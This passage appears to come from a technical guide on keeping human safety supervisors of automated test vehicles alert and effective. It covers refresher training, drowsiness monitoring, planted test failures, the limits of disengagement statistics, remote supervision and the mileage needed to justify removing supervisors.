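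None of these experiments trained people to catch failures in a real vehicle and then tested them weeks later. It is therefore reasonable to expect closed-course training to improve takeover skill, but there is less reason to expect it to improve recognition, and very little to assume that supervisors will remain attentive.

Attention is particularly hard to assess in training because failures are frequent there. A trainee who faces a failure in one of every ten approaches has good reason to watch closely. People miss more targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect), so a perfect score on the track is weak evidence that a supervisor will catch a failure after 50 shifts without one.

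Neither Uber's practice with motorised dummies nor the two hours of training in Google's employee trial was enough to keep people watching the road.

For the closed-course stage, the consortium recommends frequent exercises at random times that test trainees' responses and make them more aware of where their attention is, so that they can bring it back to the road. Favaro and colleagues recommend teaching supervisors from the start about the causes and signs of fatigue, and giving the same lessons to trainers, engineers and support staff. This may help someone recognise that they need a break, but it is less likely to help with complacency, because a complacent supervisor feels fine.

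The supervisors in the Chinese interviews described constantly making judgements, so training should cover judgement as well as reflexes. An instructor can pause a recorded drive before a junction and ask the trainee what the vehicle should do, what it might get wrong, and when they would take over. Driving simulators are useful for practising failures too dangerous to stage on a track, though the consortium warns that they can't fully reproduce how a vehicle feels.

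### How often to refresh

Bainbridge observed that manual skill fades without use, which suggests that supervisors won't retain all the skills they learn in initial training. The consortium recommends refreshers because supervisors rarely use some skills on public roads, but it leaves the interval to each company. It distinguishes refreshers, which everyone takes, from remedial training after an infraction, a poor review or an extended absence. Favaro and colleagues add retraining and recertification for supervisors who have frequent or severe episodes of fatigue.

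In the middle stage of the illustrative program, a supervisor encounters about five dangerous failures in a year of 250 shifts. If the program holds a two-hour closed-course session every three months, with ten planted failures each time, the supervisor practises on 40 failures a year, eight times as many as on the road. The sessions take eight hours a year, or about one shift in 250.

The right interval between refresher trainings depends on how quickly supervisors' responses slow down. Suppose supervisors respond in 1.0 second on average just after training, with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, and slow by 0.05 seconds a month without practice. If they have 1.7 seconds to respond, about 4% of responses are late at first, rising to 10% after a little under four months. A program that wants to stay below 10% would therefore need a refresher every three months.

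The program can measure this decline by timing the supervisor's response to the first planted failure of each refresher, before the supervisor has warmed up. As far as possible, it should not announce the date or exact time of that failure. Averaging response times over the whole session would hide the decline, because people are likely to regain their speed after a few attempts.

A small program will struggle to show that a longer interval is safe. In this example, late responses rise from 4% to 10% when supervisors respond 0.19 seconds slower on average. To have a good chance of detecting that slowing, a program comparing supervisors at three months with others at six would need about 70 in each group. A program with 20 supervisors would probably find no difference even if there was one, so it should keep the shorter interval until it has better evidence.

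Supervisors need some refresher training outside the regular schedule. If an update removes false braking or changes how the vehicle approaches crossings, they have to relearn how it normally behaves. They could spend an hour on the track with the new version before supervising it in traffic. That hour would include at least one planted failure of the kind the engineers think is now most likely.

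### Should mature vehicles need less training?

Favaro and colleagues cite the revised J3018 when they warn against less specialised training for supervisors of late-stage prototypes. They accept that supervisors may need less training on the system's technical limits, but urge caution about reducing training on fatigue and complacency, because a better vehicle gives the supervisor less to do. They also complain that US and British guidance mentions fatigue only briefly, mostly in relation to the need for driver monitoring.

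The guidance is probably based on how prototypes change during development. An early prototype behaves erratically and has many known faults. Its supervisor has to understand those faults, take over often, and sometimes recover from a violent manoeuvre. A late prototype has passed far more tests, has fewer limits to memorise and behaves more like a finished product. A company near launch also needs more supervisors, and may want people who resemble ordinary drivers.

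Koopman and Osyk, by contrast, would make training more rigorous as the system enters their "valley of degraded supervision". The consortium leans the same way on attention, since it expects supervisors to have to stay vigilant for longer as failures become rarer. The California DMV requires instruction that matches a driver's experience to the system's technical maturity, but doesn't say whether a more mature system calls for more training or less, so a company could cite the rule in support of either position.

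In the worked example, better training that halved the miss rate would prevent 5 crashes per million miles in the early stage, 10 in the middle stage and 0.5 in the late stage. These figures support Koopman and Osyk for the middle stage and partly justify the guidance for the late stage. But fleets usually grow as the system matures, so a program driving 200,000 miles in the early stage would avoid one crash, while one driving 6 million miles in the late stage would avoid three.

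Part of the disagreement comes from treating specialised training as a single quantity. A supervisor of a late prototype may need to learn fewer known faults and practise less with erratic steering, but they need more refreshers, because road testing no longer provides practice, and more experience of silent failures that look almost like normal driving. A company can reasonably cut lessons on faults that its engineers have fixed, but it has no good reason to cut track training with deliberately introduced failures, which may be the only dangerous failures its supervisors ever see.

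## Checking that supervisors are alert and still catch failures

A supervisor who passes every closed-course test may still become less alert after months of uneventful driving, so a program has to keep checking its supervisors on the road. Cameras can monitor them for drowsiness and distraction all day. Checking whether they would still catch a dangerous failure is much harder, because failures are rare and the ones supervisors miss may go unreported.

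### Cameras, self-reports and remote ratings

Favaro and colleagues distinguish two kinds of driver monitoring system. A direct system monitors the supervisor through a camera. An indirect system infers the supervisor's state from signs such as lane keeping, but lane keeping is no use as a sign while the automated driving system is steering. When a direct system detects drowsiness or distraction, it can sound a tone, vibrate the seat and flash a light.

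Under Waymo's framework, supervisors also complete a sleepiness survey that can lead to an extra break. It uses the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which has nine points from extremely alert to extremely sleepy. Supervisors rate their last five minutes when they begin or resume monitoring, so a good score reflects their alertness at the start of a stint, before vigilance declines. Two people may also mean different things by the same score, so Favaro and colleagues recommend practising on standard examples first.

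Remote raters add an outside view. They watch live video from two cameras and assign one of five levels of drowsiness.

| Level | Typical signs |
|---|---|
| Not drowsy | Fast blinks, short glances around, occasional movement |
| Slightly drowsy | Slower blinks, longer glances, a less alert look |
| Moderately drowsy | Rubbing the face or eyes, restlessness, or staring at a fixed point |
| Very drowsy | Eyelids closed for 2 seconds or longer, eyes rolling |
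| Extremely drowsy | Eyelids closed for more than 4 seconds, long inactivity, large movements on dozing off or waking |

The clearest signs of drowsiness can come too late to prevent harm. In the braking example at 40 mph, the supervisor had 1.7 seconds to respond, so a failure could begin and the time to respond could run out while the supervisor's eyes were closed for two seconds. A cautious program would act on signs of moderate drowsiness, such as eye rubbing, even though alert people sometimes rub their eyes too.

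Favaro and colleagues describe two ways a warning reaches someone who can act on it. In one, the camera system alerts the supervisor at once and sends the video to several raters, who each judge it independently. In the other, a rater who periodically checks on supervisors gives a high rating, and a manager contacts the supervisor immediately while more raters check the judgement. Supervisors who say they are very tired don't have to wait for either, because their own report takes precedence.

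The raters can't tell a flagged video from a routine one, so they don't expect to see a drowsy person. They also have to pass a test on videos of people at different levels of sleepiness. Measuring how often raters agree lets the company decide how many raters it needs and which ones need more training.

### How far to trust an alarm

Even a good camera system raises many false alarms, because supervisors are alert most of the time. Suppose supervisors are drowsy in 1% of minutes, and the camera flags 90% of drowsy minutes and 2% of alert ones. In 10,000 minutes, it would flag 90 drowsy minutes and 198 alert ones, so only 31% of its flags would be correct.

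Human raters can remove most of the false alarms. If three raters are each right 90% of the time and the majority decides, they confirm about 87 of the 90 correct flags and only 5 or 6 of the 198 false ones. About 94% of confirmed flags are then correct. This assumes the raters' mistakes are independent, but a dark or blurred video could mislead all three. Favaro and colleagues suggest high-resolution video with constant infrared lighting day and night. They acknowledge that earlier research found problems with observers' ratings of sleepiness, which is one reason they combine several measures.

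The raters can't correct the camera's misses this way, because they never receive those videos as alarms. Routine checks catch some of the misses. A rater who checks each supervisor every 30 minutes has about a one in three chance of seeing a drowsy spell that lasts ten minutes.

A program should measure its camera's accuracy itself instead of relying on the supplier's figure. Favaro and colleagues suggest comparing the camera's flags with surveys that supervisors fill in soon afterwards. A survey can disagree with a correct flag, since people don't always notice their own fatigue. As a simpler check, staff can sit in a parked vehicle and close their eyes for two seconds or look down at their lap to see whether the camera flags it. They can repeat this with and without sunglasses, by day and at night.

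### Why eyes on the road don't prove readiness

A camera can show that supervisors are looking at the road, but not that they expect to have to act. Most of the people who crashed in the Swedish test-track experiments had expected the car to act. Favaro and colleagues cite research concluding that engagement checks should cover whether people understand the need to act, as well as where they look and whether they hold the wheel.

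Research has described local sleep, in which parts of the brain, possibly including those that control steering movements, enter a sleep state while the person is awake. Someone in that state may look normal on camera.

Camera data can still give useful warnings over longer periods. In the Swedish experiments, most people who crashed had been watching the road too little beforehand. Software that only times single long glances could miss this, so it should also track the total time each supervisor watches the road. Some people crashed without showing this sign, however, so a program can use a camera to identify supervisors who are clearly unfit to continue but not to confirm that the others are ready.

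### What disengagement counts hide

Many programs already count disengagements, and a falling count looks like progress. The illustrative figures below compare two periods of equal mileage.

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures | 100 | 50 |
| Share that supervisors catch | 95% | 80% |
| Disengagements | 95 | 40 |
| Misses | 5 | 10 |

Disengagements fall by 58% while misses double, which a manager couldn't tell from the count alone.

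The problem would be even harder to see in a real count, which also includes precautionary takeovers. If supervisors made 1,000 of those in each period, total disengagements would fall from 1,095 to 1,040, or about 5%. A manager could easily dismiss that as ordinary fluctuation.

Rising disengagement counts are just as ambiguous. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, notes "a sharp decline" in the average distance between disengagements for Nuro, an automated vehicle company, from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025, which means the disengagement rate more than tripled. Nuro's system may have got worse, but harder streets or supervisors taking over earlier could produce the same figures. The rate would also have risen if supervisors had started catching failures they used to miss, which would have made testing safer.

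Separating disengagements by who started them helps show whether supervisors are alert. In a review of earlier work, Song and colleagues cite a study of California's reports in which people initiated only 25% of disengagements and the system initiated the rest. When the system switches itself off with a warning, the disengagement is very weak evidence of whether the supervisor was watching. The supervisor's own takeovers are better evidence, particularly those made without a system warning.

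Song and colleagues cite a finding that one in 178 disengagements led to a crash. That rate, about 0.6%, isn't the share of dangerous failures that supervisors missed, because the disengagement count includes routine takeovers and leaves out failures that nobody noticed.

### Finding misses in recordings

A supervisor can miss a failure without a crash following, because another driver swerves or the backup brake stops the vehicle. The vehicle's recordings may still show these misses. Engineers can search the recordings for moments when the vehicle passed very close to someone, ran a red light or made another driver brake hard, and check whether the supervisor reacted. They should also review a random sample of ordinary driving, since an automatic search finds only the kinds of events they thought to look for.

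Reviewers won't find every miss, but they can estimate how many they have overlooked. In the second period above, supervisors corrected 40 failures. Suppose reviewers search the recordings without knowing when supervisors took over, and find 25 failures, 20 of which supervisors had corrected. That suggests supervisors catch 80% of failures, so there were about 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 failures in total and 10 misses. The reviewers found five of those misses, so they overlooked about five.

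This estimate assumes that reviewers are equally likely to find a failure whether or not the supervisor caught it. Subtle failures probably escape both, so the true number of misses is likely higher. Takeovers are also hard to hide from reviewers, since the vehicle's motion changes when a person brakes. One solution is to cut each recording just before the takeover and simulate the rest.

Simulation can also show which takeovers prevented a crash, as in Waymo's analysis of its 2019 data. Engineers learn more if they keep the takeover in the simulation but delay it. In the example at 40 mph, suppose a supervisor brakes 1.2 seconds after the vehicle should have begun to brake. Engineers rerun the event with the braking 0.1 seconds later, then 0.2 seconds later, and so on. If the vehicle still stops in time with a delay of 0.5 seconds but not with 0.6, the supervisor had a margin of about half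 a second.

Tracking margins, the time to spare when a supervisor responds, can show a decline before anyone crashes. Suppose margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds. With an average margin of 0.9 seconds, about 1% of responses would come too late. If the average fell to 0.4 seconds, about 16% would. A program that checked only whether each takeover succeeded might miss the decline for weeks.

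The recorded margins look better than they should because they leave out failures where the supervisor never took over. Engineers have to count the misses found in the review as responses that came too late. They should also compare margins only between similar kinds of failure, since a new software version may produce failures that give all supervisors less time to respond.

### Planting failures without endangering anyone

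A program may have to wait years for enough real failures to judge its supervisors. It can plant failures instead, but the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium limits these to closed courses. Song and colleagues mention that some disengagements in California's reports came from planned fault injection, so companies appear to have planted faults on public roads as well. They may have done this mainly to test whether the system would detect the fault.

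On a public road, it is safer to keep the vehicle driving correctly and test whether the supervisor responds to something other than a driving error. The tests below range from the easiest to run to the most like a real failure.

| Test | What the supervisor does | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| A light comes on at an unpredictable time | Presses a button on the wheel | Whether they are judging the vehicle's driving |
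| The vehicle announces an object that isn't there, such as a parked truck | Presses the button to reject it | Whether they would brake in time |
| A simulator at the depot plays a recorded failure partway through the shift | Brakes or steers | Whether they would expect the failure on the road |
| The route passes through a closed course, where the vehicle fails without notice | Takes over | How they behave when they don't know they are on a test track |

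Supervisors should know that the program runs such tests, but not when. They also need a firm rule to treat anything that looks like a failure as real. Otherwise a supervisor might see the vehicle heading for a cyclist and wonder whether it is a test.

This problem is much easier in airport security, where software can add a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag and then show the screener whether they found it. The planted weapon looks like a real one, calls for the same response and puts nobody at risk. A factory can mix secretly marked faulty parts into a batch and count how many an inspector rejects. Neither method transfers well to road testing, because a planted failure that looks just like a real one is as dangerous as a real one.

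The resemblance between test events and real failures matters if the tests are meant to keep supervisors ready as well as measure them. In Wolfe and colleagues' search experiments, adding common targets of a different kind didn't help people find the rare ones. Pressing a button when a light comes on may therefore keep supervisors awake without making them any more likely to notice that the vehicle isn't braking.

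In the road-clip experiments, people missed more of the rare hazards when they got feedback after every answer than when they got it only after a miss. The groups were small and made up of different people, but the difference suggests telling supervisors about each planted failure they miss, without giving them feedback after every hour without one.

### How planting changes the behaviour it measures

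Planting failures makes them more common, and people miss fewer targets when targets are common. In the middle stage of the illustrative program, a supervisor encounters one real failure in 50 shifts. If the program plants one in every shift, the supervisor encounters 51 in that time, so the test measures how well someone catches failures when they expect one every day.

The size of the error depends on *a*, the exponent for how strongly the miss rate rises as failures become rarer. With *a* at 0.3, roughly the value from the laboratory experiments, making failures 51 times as common cuts the miss rate to less than a third of what it was. If supervisors missed 3% of the planted failures, they would miss about 10% of failures when none were planted.

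One solution is to keep planting failures at the same rate throughout testing. The measured miss rate then reflects supervisors' actual working conditions, and supervisors may also miss fewer real failures. Both benefits depend on supervisors responding to planted and real failures in the same way. If they learn to recognise planted failures, they may catch those but still miss real ones.

Another solution is to vary how often failures are planted and measure how the miss rate changes. Suppose one group gets a planted failure every shift and misses 4% of them, while another gets one every ten shifts and misses 8%. The miss rate doubles when failures become ten times rarer, so *a* is about 0.3. If the same pattern continues, supervisors who face one failure in 50 shifts would miss about 13%.

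To have a good chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 4% and 8%, the program needs about 550 planted failures in each group. At one planted failure per ten shifts, each group needs 5,500 shifts, or 275 days for 20 vehicles running one shift a day. Only a large fleet could finish before its software had changed too much for the result to apply. Such a fleet would, however, be measuring the miss rate, which determines whether a better system can make testing more dangerous.

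### How many trials are enough

A perfect score on a few planted failures proves very little. If supervisors miss a share *p* of failures, the chance that they catch all of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound after *n* trials without a miss, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 3 ÷ *n*

After 60 trials without a miss, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is about 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a miss. If supervisors miss any failures, the program needs more trials to support the same claim.

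| Misses | Trials needed to show a rate below 5% | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

Before the trials start, a program has to decide how many to run and how many misses to accept. Supervisors who miss 5% of failures have about a 5% chance of getting through 60 trials without a miss. If the program repeats the test up to five times and keeps the best result, that chance rises to 21%.

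The bound describes how a bad system would probably have scored. The probability that the miss rate is below 5% also depends on what someone had reason to believe before the test, so a 95% bound doesn't make that probability 95%. Zhao and colleagues explain this distinction for vehicle failure rates. Suppose a manager thinks the miss rate is either 1% or 5%, with equal chances. After 60 trials without a miss, the probability that it is 1% rises to 92%. If the manager had given the lower rate only a 10% chance beforehand, the probability would be 57%.

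Zhao and colleagues warn that when failures are rare, an unjustified starting belief can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. Their method uses only the defensible part of that belief and calculates the least favourable result consistent with it. A manager without good earlier evidence about supervisors should use the simpler bound and report the number of trials beside it.

The trials should include the supervisors, roads and hours that the program's claims will cover. Sixty trials with the best supervisor on sunny mornings can't show how the fleet performs at night. The combined result also doesn't show differences between supervisors. If 20 supervisors share 300 trials, each gets 15, and someone who misses 10% of failures has about a one in five chance of catching all 15.

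The acceptable miss rate depends on how often the system fails. A program might, for example, accept at most one crash from a system failure per 250,000 miles, roughly the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers in the IIHS comparison.

| Miles per dangerous failure | Highest acceptable miss rate | Trials without a miss needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04% | About 7,500 |
| 5,000 | 2% | 149 |
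| 500,000 | Any | None |

An early program will not run 7,500 planted failures, so it has to reduce the danger in other ways, such as low speeds and more testing on a closed track. In the late stage, the program would meet its limit even if supervisors missed every failure, provided its estimate of the failure rate is right. Planted failures are most useful in the middle stage, where 149 trials are feasible and supervisors might well miss more than 2% of failures.

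### Signs that should stop or restrict testing

A manager under pressure to drive more miles can find a reason to treat a bad result as an exception. A program should therefore set its limits in advance and have someone whose job doesn't depend on mileage enforce them. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| A supervisor's eyes close for two seconds, or raters confirm a high level of drowsiness | The supervisor pulls over and a colleague retrieves the vehicle |
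| The camera or its video link stops working | The supervisor drives back manually |
| The backup brake stops the vehicle for a real hazard before the supervisor reacts | All vehicles with that software avoid similar roads until engineers have reviewed the event |
| The average margin in replays falls by half | The program shortens stints, adds a second person and opens no new routes |
| Supervisors miss 2 of 60 planted failures, which leaves an upper bound of about 10% | The program keeps to its simplest roads while it retrains supervisors and repeats the test |
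| Disengagements fall, but reviewers find as many failures as before | Public testing stops until the program knows why |

A supervisor who has a drowsy episode should end their shift, but they should not be dismissed for a first episode, because that would teach others to hide their fatigue. If a supervisor is repeatedly fatigued, Favaro and colleagues recommend that the employer first review their schedule and offer more training. If that doesn't help, the employer can restrict or suspend their permission to operate the vehicles.

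Under rules it approved in April 2026, the California DMV may also restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which it operates. Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, reports that the DMV barred Waymo's vehicles from the state's freeways because it considered them an "imminent hazard". The vehicles had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

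That case concerned the robotaxis' driving rather than their supervision, but the legal test suits a testing program too. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines an imminent hazard as a condition substantially likely to cause severe injury before an investigation can finish. A manager who waits to understand a missed failure before restricting the fleet exposes the public to the same failure in the meantime.

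### What California's reports can and can't show

California published the most widely used disengagement figures, but its latest reports are among the last of their kind. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) covers more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025. The reports give the place and circumstances of each disengagement. They exclude simulation, private roads, other states, and vehicles operating under deployment permits, and the DMV says it did not design them for comparing companies.

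The total mileage also includes unsupervised driving. In the previous year's figures, from the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), about 12% of the 4.5 million test miles had no safety driver.

The old definition also left room for judgement. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, required companies to count a deactivation when the technology failed or when safe operation required the driver to take over immediately. Two companies could reasonably disagree about whether a cautious takeover met that standard. According to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the agency agreed to replace the measure after comments on its proposed rules.

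The replacement requires companies to report system failures, hard braking, crashes and monthly mileage. The exact duties depend on the permit and on whether the vehicle needs a driver, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

The rules count only malfunctions as system failures, so the reports could leave out some of the most dangerous errors. A company might argue that software like Uber's in Tempe, which did not account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, was working as designed.

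The braking reports are more precise. A company must report each time the automated driving system brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows the vehicle by at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph), on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Each report includes the kind of object that triggered the braking, or notes that the system recognised none. Combined with monthly mileage, the reports can show how often a company's vehicles brake hard for no recognised object, which matters because hard braking can injure supervisors. They can't show how often a vehicle failed to brake, and they don't cover roads with lower speed limits.

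Crash reports could reveal some of the failures that supervisors missed, but a reader has to examine them one by one. Song and colleagues studied 168 California crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the vehicle had been driving itself. Of these, 62% were rear-end collisions, and in 41% the automated vehicle had stopped, so many probably did not involve a supervisor missing a failure. A disengagement occurred in 24% of the crashes, and in about two-thirds of those the collision came next. Some of those supervisors may have reacted too late, and others may have taken over when the crash was already unavoidable.

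Neither the old reports nor the new ones show how many failures supervisors missed when no crash followed, how supervisors responded to planted failures, or how long they had been watching. An outsider can use the reports to ask a company why its hard braking has increased or its system failures have fallen, but would have to ask for the company's own test results to find out whether its supervisors would catch the next failure.

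## Deciding when a supervisor can watch from elsewhere or leave

Once a testing program has estimated how often its system fails and how often its supervisors miss a failure, it can decide whether the supervisor still has to sit in the driver's seat. It can take intermediate steps between keeping the supervisor there and running the vehicle empty.

| Arrangement | What the person must notice | What they can do |
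|---|---|---|
| Driver's seat | Every dangerous failure, including silent ones | Brake, steer or accelerate at once |
| Front passenger seat | The same, from the side | Usually only stop the vehicle |
| Remote monitoring of one or several vehicles | The same, on video and with a delay | Stop the vehicle or drive it remotely, if the link works |
| Remote assistance on request | Nothing until the vehicle asks for help | Answer a question or suggest a route; at some companies, drive |

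The first three arrangements all require continuous monitoring, so vigilance is no easier from the passenger seat or a remote desk. Moving the supervisor there mostly reduces what they can do when they notice a problem.

### The passenger seat

A supervisor in the passenger seat normally has no pedals or steering wheel. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, reports that Tesla's robotaxi monitors keep a finger on a kill switch. Pressing a button is quicker than moving a foot to the brake, but the benefit depends on how hard the vehicle then brakes.

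In the earlier example of a vehicle that fails to brake at 40 mph, a supervisor who could brake at 7 m/s² had 1.7 seconds to respond. If the stop button brakes at only 5 m/s², the supervisor has 1.2 seconds. If it triggers a comfortable stop at 3 m/s², the supervisor has no time to respond, because the vehicle should already have been braking at that rate. A manager should therefore measure the button's stopping distance before moving anyone out of the driver's seat.

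The button also does little about unwanted steering. If the vehicle veers into the oncoming lane, stopping it may leave it there.

### Watching over a video link

A remote supervisor sees the road through cameras and can't feel the vehicle slow down. If the video and the stop command together take half a second, the supervisor has 1.2 seconds to respond instead of 1.7. In the earlier illustration, losing that half second raised the share of late responses from 4% to 31%. When the link fails, nobody is supervising, so the vehicle must already be able to stop safely by itself.

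Remote monitoring saves money mainly when one person watches several vehicles. With one failure per 5,000 miles and 100 miles per vehicle each shift, a supervisor of one vehicle encounters a failure every 50 shifts on average, while a supervisor of ten encounters one every five. These more frequent encounters may not solve the problem of rarity, because ten vehicles also produce ten times as much uneventful driving. The prevalence experiments varied the share of images that contained a target, whereas adding vehicles leaves the share of driving that contains a failure unchanged.

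The supervisor also divides their attention among several vehicles. Suppose each vehicle needs three minutes of help once an hour, at random times, and the supervisor misses every failure that begins while they are helping another vehicle, plus 10% of the rest.

| Vehicles per supervisor | Shifts between failures | Chance of being busy with another vehicle | Miss rate | Crashes per million miles |
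|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0% | 10% | 20 |
| 3 | 17 | 10% | 19% | 38 |
| 10 | 5 | 37% | 43% | 87 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they apply to a supervisor who watches all the screens at once when not busy. Suppose the supervisor instead looks at ten screens in turn, for one second each, and needs one second to respond. To stop a failure within 1.7 seconds, they have to be looking at the right screen at some point during the first 0.7 seconds, and the chance of that is about 17%. If they have 15 seconds, they will see the failure in time. One person can therefore watch several vehicles for slow problems, such as a blocked lane, but not for a failure to brake.

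The table also assumes that vehicles need help independently of each other. Engadget reports that a malfunction in Wuhan, China, stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road, and power cuts can also make robotaxis block traffic. If ten remote staff spent three minutes on each of 100 stopped vehicles, the last vehicle would wait about half an hour. A program that staffs for an average hour will have too few people when many vehicles stop at once.

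### Remote assistance when the vehicle asks

In remote assistance, the vehicle drives itself until it detects that it can't proceed, then slows or stops and sends a request for help. A person then looks at the scene to answer a specific question. Nobody watches for rare failures, which removes the vigilance problem for that person. They may handle many requests a shift and can do other work in between.

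But the arrangement depends on the vehicle detecting its own difficulty. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software tracked the pedestrian for more than four seconds without determining that she was in the vehicle's path, so there would have been nothing to trigger a call for help. Engadget mentions two more recent examples, a Waymo recall after several of its taxis drove into flooded streets, and a Zoox recall in July 2026 of more than a hundred vehicles that could fail to identify smoke, after one drove into an active emergency.

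A program can measure this ability while the supervisor is still in the driver's seat. Remote staff answer the vehicle's requests as they would after the supervisor leaves the seat, and engineers count the situations in which the vehicle needed help but didn't ask. If it asks in all of 300 situations where it needs help, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share it fails to recognise is about 1%. Those 300 should include hard cases such as smoke, floodwater and hand signals from police, because a vehicle that always asks for help behind a parked truck may still drive into floodwater without asking.

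Whether a supervisor can work remotely also depends on what remote staff do after the vehicle sends a request. In a February 2026 letter to US Senator Ed Markey, Waymo wrote that its remote staff make suggestions, which the system can accept or reject. *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, a UA.News retelling of an Electrek article, reports one exception, in which trained Waymo staff can move a blocked vehicle forward at up to 2 mph with fixed steering angles. Waymo wrote that it had used this only in training.

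Tesla lets remote staff drive its robotaxis. Five have crashed while staff were driving them remotely, hitting a parked SUV, a dumpster, a tree stump, a fence and a construction barrier. UA.News gives speeds for four of the crashes, ranging from 0.4 to 9 mph. The fence crash happened even though a safety monitor was on board. The monitor had been unable to get the vehicle moving, and the remote driver drove it over a curb.

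Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows*, points out that every remote takeover in the federal data ended in a collision, but the data come from crash reports and would leave out any takeover that went well. Tesla doesn't publish how often remote staff take over, and without that number nobody can calculate how risky remote driving is. The crashes do show that a vehicle in difficulty can stop safely and then crash because of the remote help it gets.

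### The test for removal

Without a supervisor, every dangerous failure leads to a crash, so the crash rate rises from the failure rate times the supervisor's miss rate to the full failure rate. The system therefore has to be safe enough on its own, however badly its supervisors perform.

In the illustrative program's middle stage, there are 200 dangerous failures per million miles and supervisors miss 10% of them. Removing the supervisors would raise crashes from 20 to 200 per million miles. Even if supervisors missed 80% of the failures, removing them would raise crashes from 160 to 200. A manager who finds that supervisors have stopped paying attention therefore has a reason to improve supervision or drive fewer miles, but not to run the vehicle without a supervisor.

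In the late stage, removing the supervisor would raise crashes from one to two per million miles. Human drivers had about four police-reported crashes per million miles in the earlier comparison, so the vehicle might meet that benchmark without a supervisor. A supervisor who prevents one crash per million miles may also cause some by taking over clumsily, and removing them makes testing safer if they cause more crashes than they prevent.

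The rates in this made-up program are known, but a real manager has only estimates and should apply the test to the upper bound of the failure rate for each set of conditions.

The following conditions are one way to turn this into a decision:

- For each type of road, time of day and kind of weather, the upper bound on dangerous failures is below the limit the program set in advance.
- The vehicle has stopped safely after every fault that engineers planted on a closed course, including a lost data link.
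- In the rehearsal with remote staff, the vehicle asked for help whenever it needed it.
- Remote staff can handle many vehicles stopping at once.
- The program has written down which events would bring the supervisor back.

The first vehicles without supervisors should cover few miles, so that few crashes are expected even if the estimated failure rate is too low. Ten vehicles driving 100 miles a day cover 30,000 miles in 30 days. If the failure rate is two per million miles, as estimated, the expected number of crashes from system failures is 0.06. If the true rate is ten times higher, the expected number is 0.6.

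### How many miles would be enough

Deaths are much harder to rule out than ordinary crashes. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 analysis by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, uses the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. An automated fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. This figure comes from the rule of three, which also applies to planted failures: 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 is about 275 million.

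A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years without a death to show that its death rate is below the limit. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

Testing a vehicle's injury rate takes fewer miles than testing its death rate. If the benchmark is 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 3.9 million miles without an injury are enough. A program can therefore get direct evidence about injuries before it removes supervisors, but for deaths it has to reason from more frequent events, simulation, track tests and the design of the system. That reasoning can fail because a vehicle with few minor collisions can still have a rare flaw that kills someone.

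Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, calculate how much such earlier evidence is worth. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a vehicle is 100 times safer than human drivers. In the least favourable case consistent with that belief, there is a 10% chance that the vehicle is as dangerous as human drivers, but no more so. A vehicle that dangerous would have about a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, while the safer vehicle would have about a 99% chance. Driving that distance without a death therefore raises the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%.

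An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million miles, more than in RAND's analysis. The method therefore reduces the driving needed only for a company that can justify its confidence beforehand. In the 69-million-mile case, the assessor had nearly all of the final confidence at the start. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the vehicle to a safe stop, could provide some of this initial confidence because engineers can verify the subsystem by conventional methods.

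Both calculations assume a constant death rate, but a fatal failure would force a redesign, and the miles driven before then might not show how safe the redesigned vehicle is.

### What supervised miles can support

A clean record under supervision reflects the combined performance of the vehicle and its supervisor. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million supervised miles without a death, and its supervisors miss 10% of the failures that would otherwise kill someone. The record then shows only that the system alone would cause fewer than about 11 deaths per 100 million miles, which is ten times the rate for human drivers.

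The same problem affects figures from customers' cars. According to EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026), Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles for cars driving with its Full Self-Driving software and a person supervising. That figure is consistent with the software alone crashing about once per 640,000 miles if those drivers caught 90% of dangerous failures, or about once per 64,000 miles if they caught 99%.

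Supervised miles are useful when engineers count the failures that supervisors caught as well as those they missed. Waymo's 2019 data included 18 actual contacts and 29 more that its simulations predicted would have happened if supervisors had not taken over. If the simulations were right, driving the same miles without supervisors would have produced more than two and a half times as many contacts. Most of these events began with another road user's mistake, which an empty vehicle would also have to handle.

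Even careful counts leave out some evidence. Supervisors take over early in the most worrying situations, so the system is tested least where it is weakest. Supervisors may also do other jobs that go unrecorded, such as noticing a dirty sensor or a door that hasn't closed. A program should list these jobs and assign each to the vehicle or to someone else before the supervisor leaves.

### Waymo and Baidu

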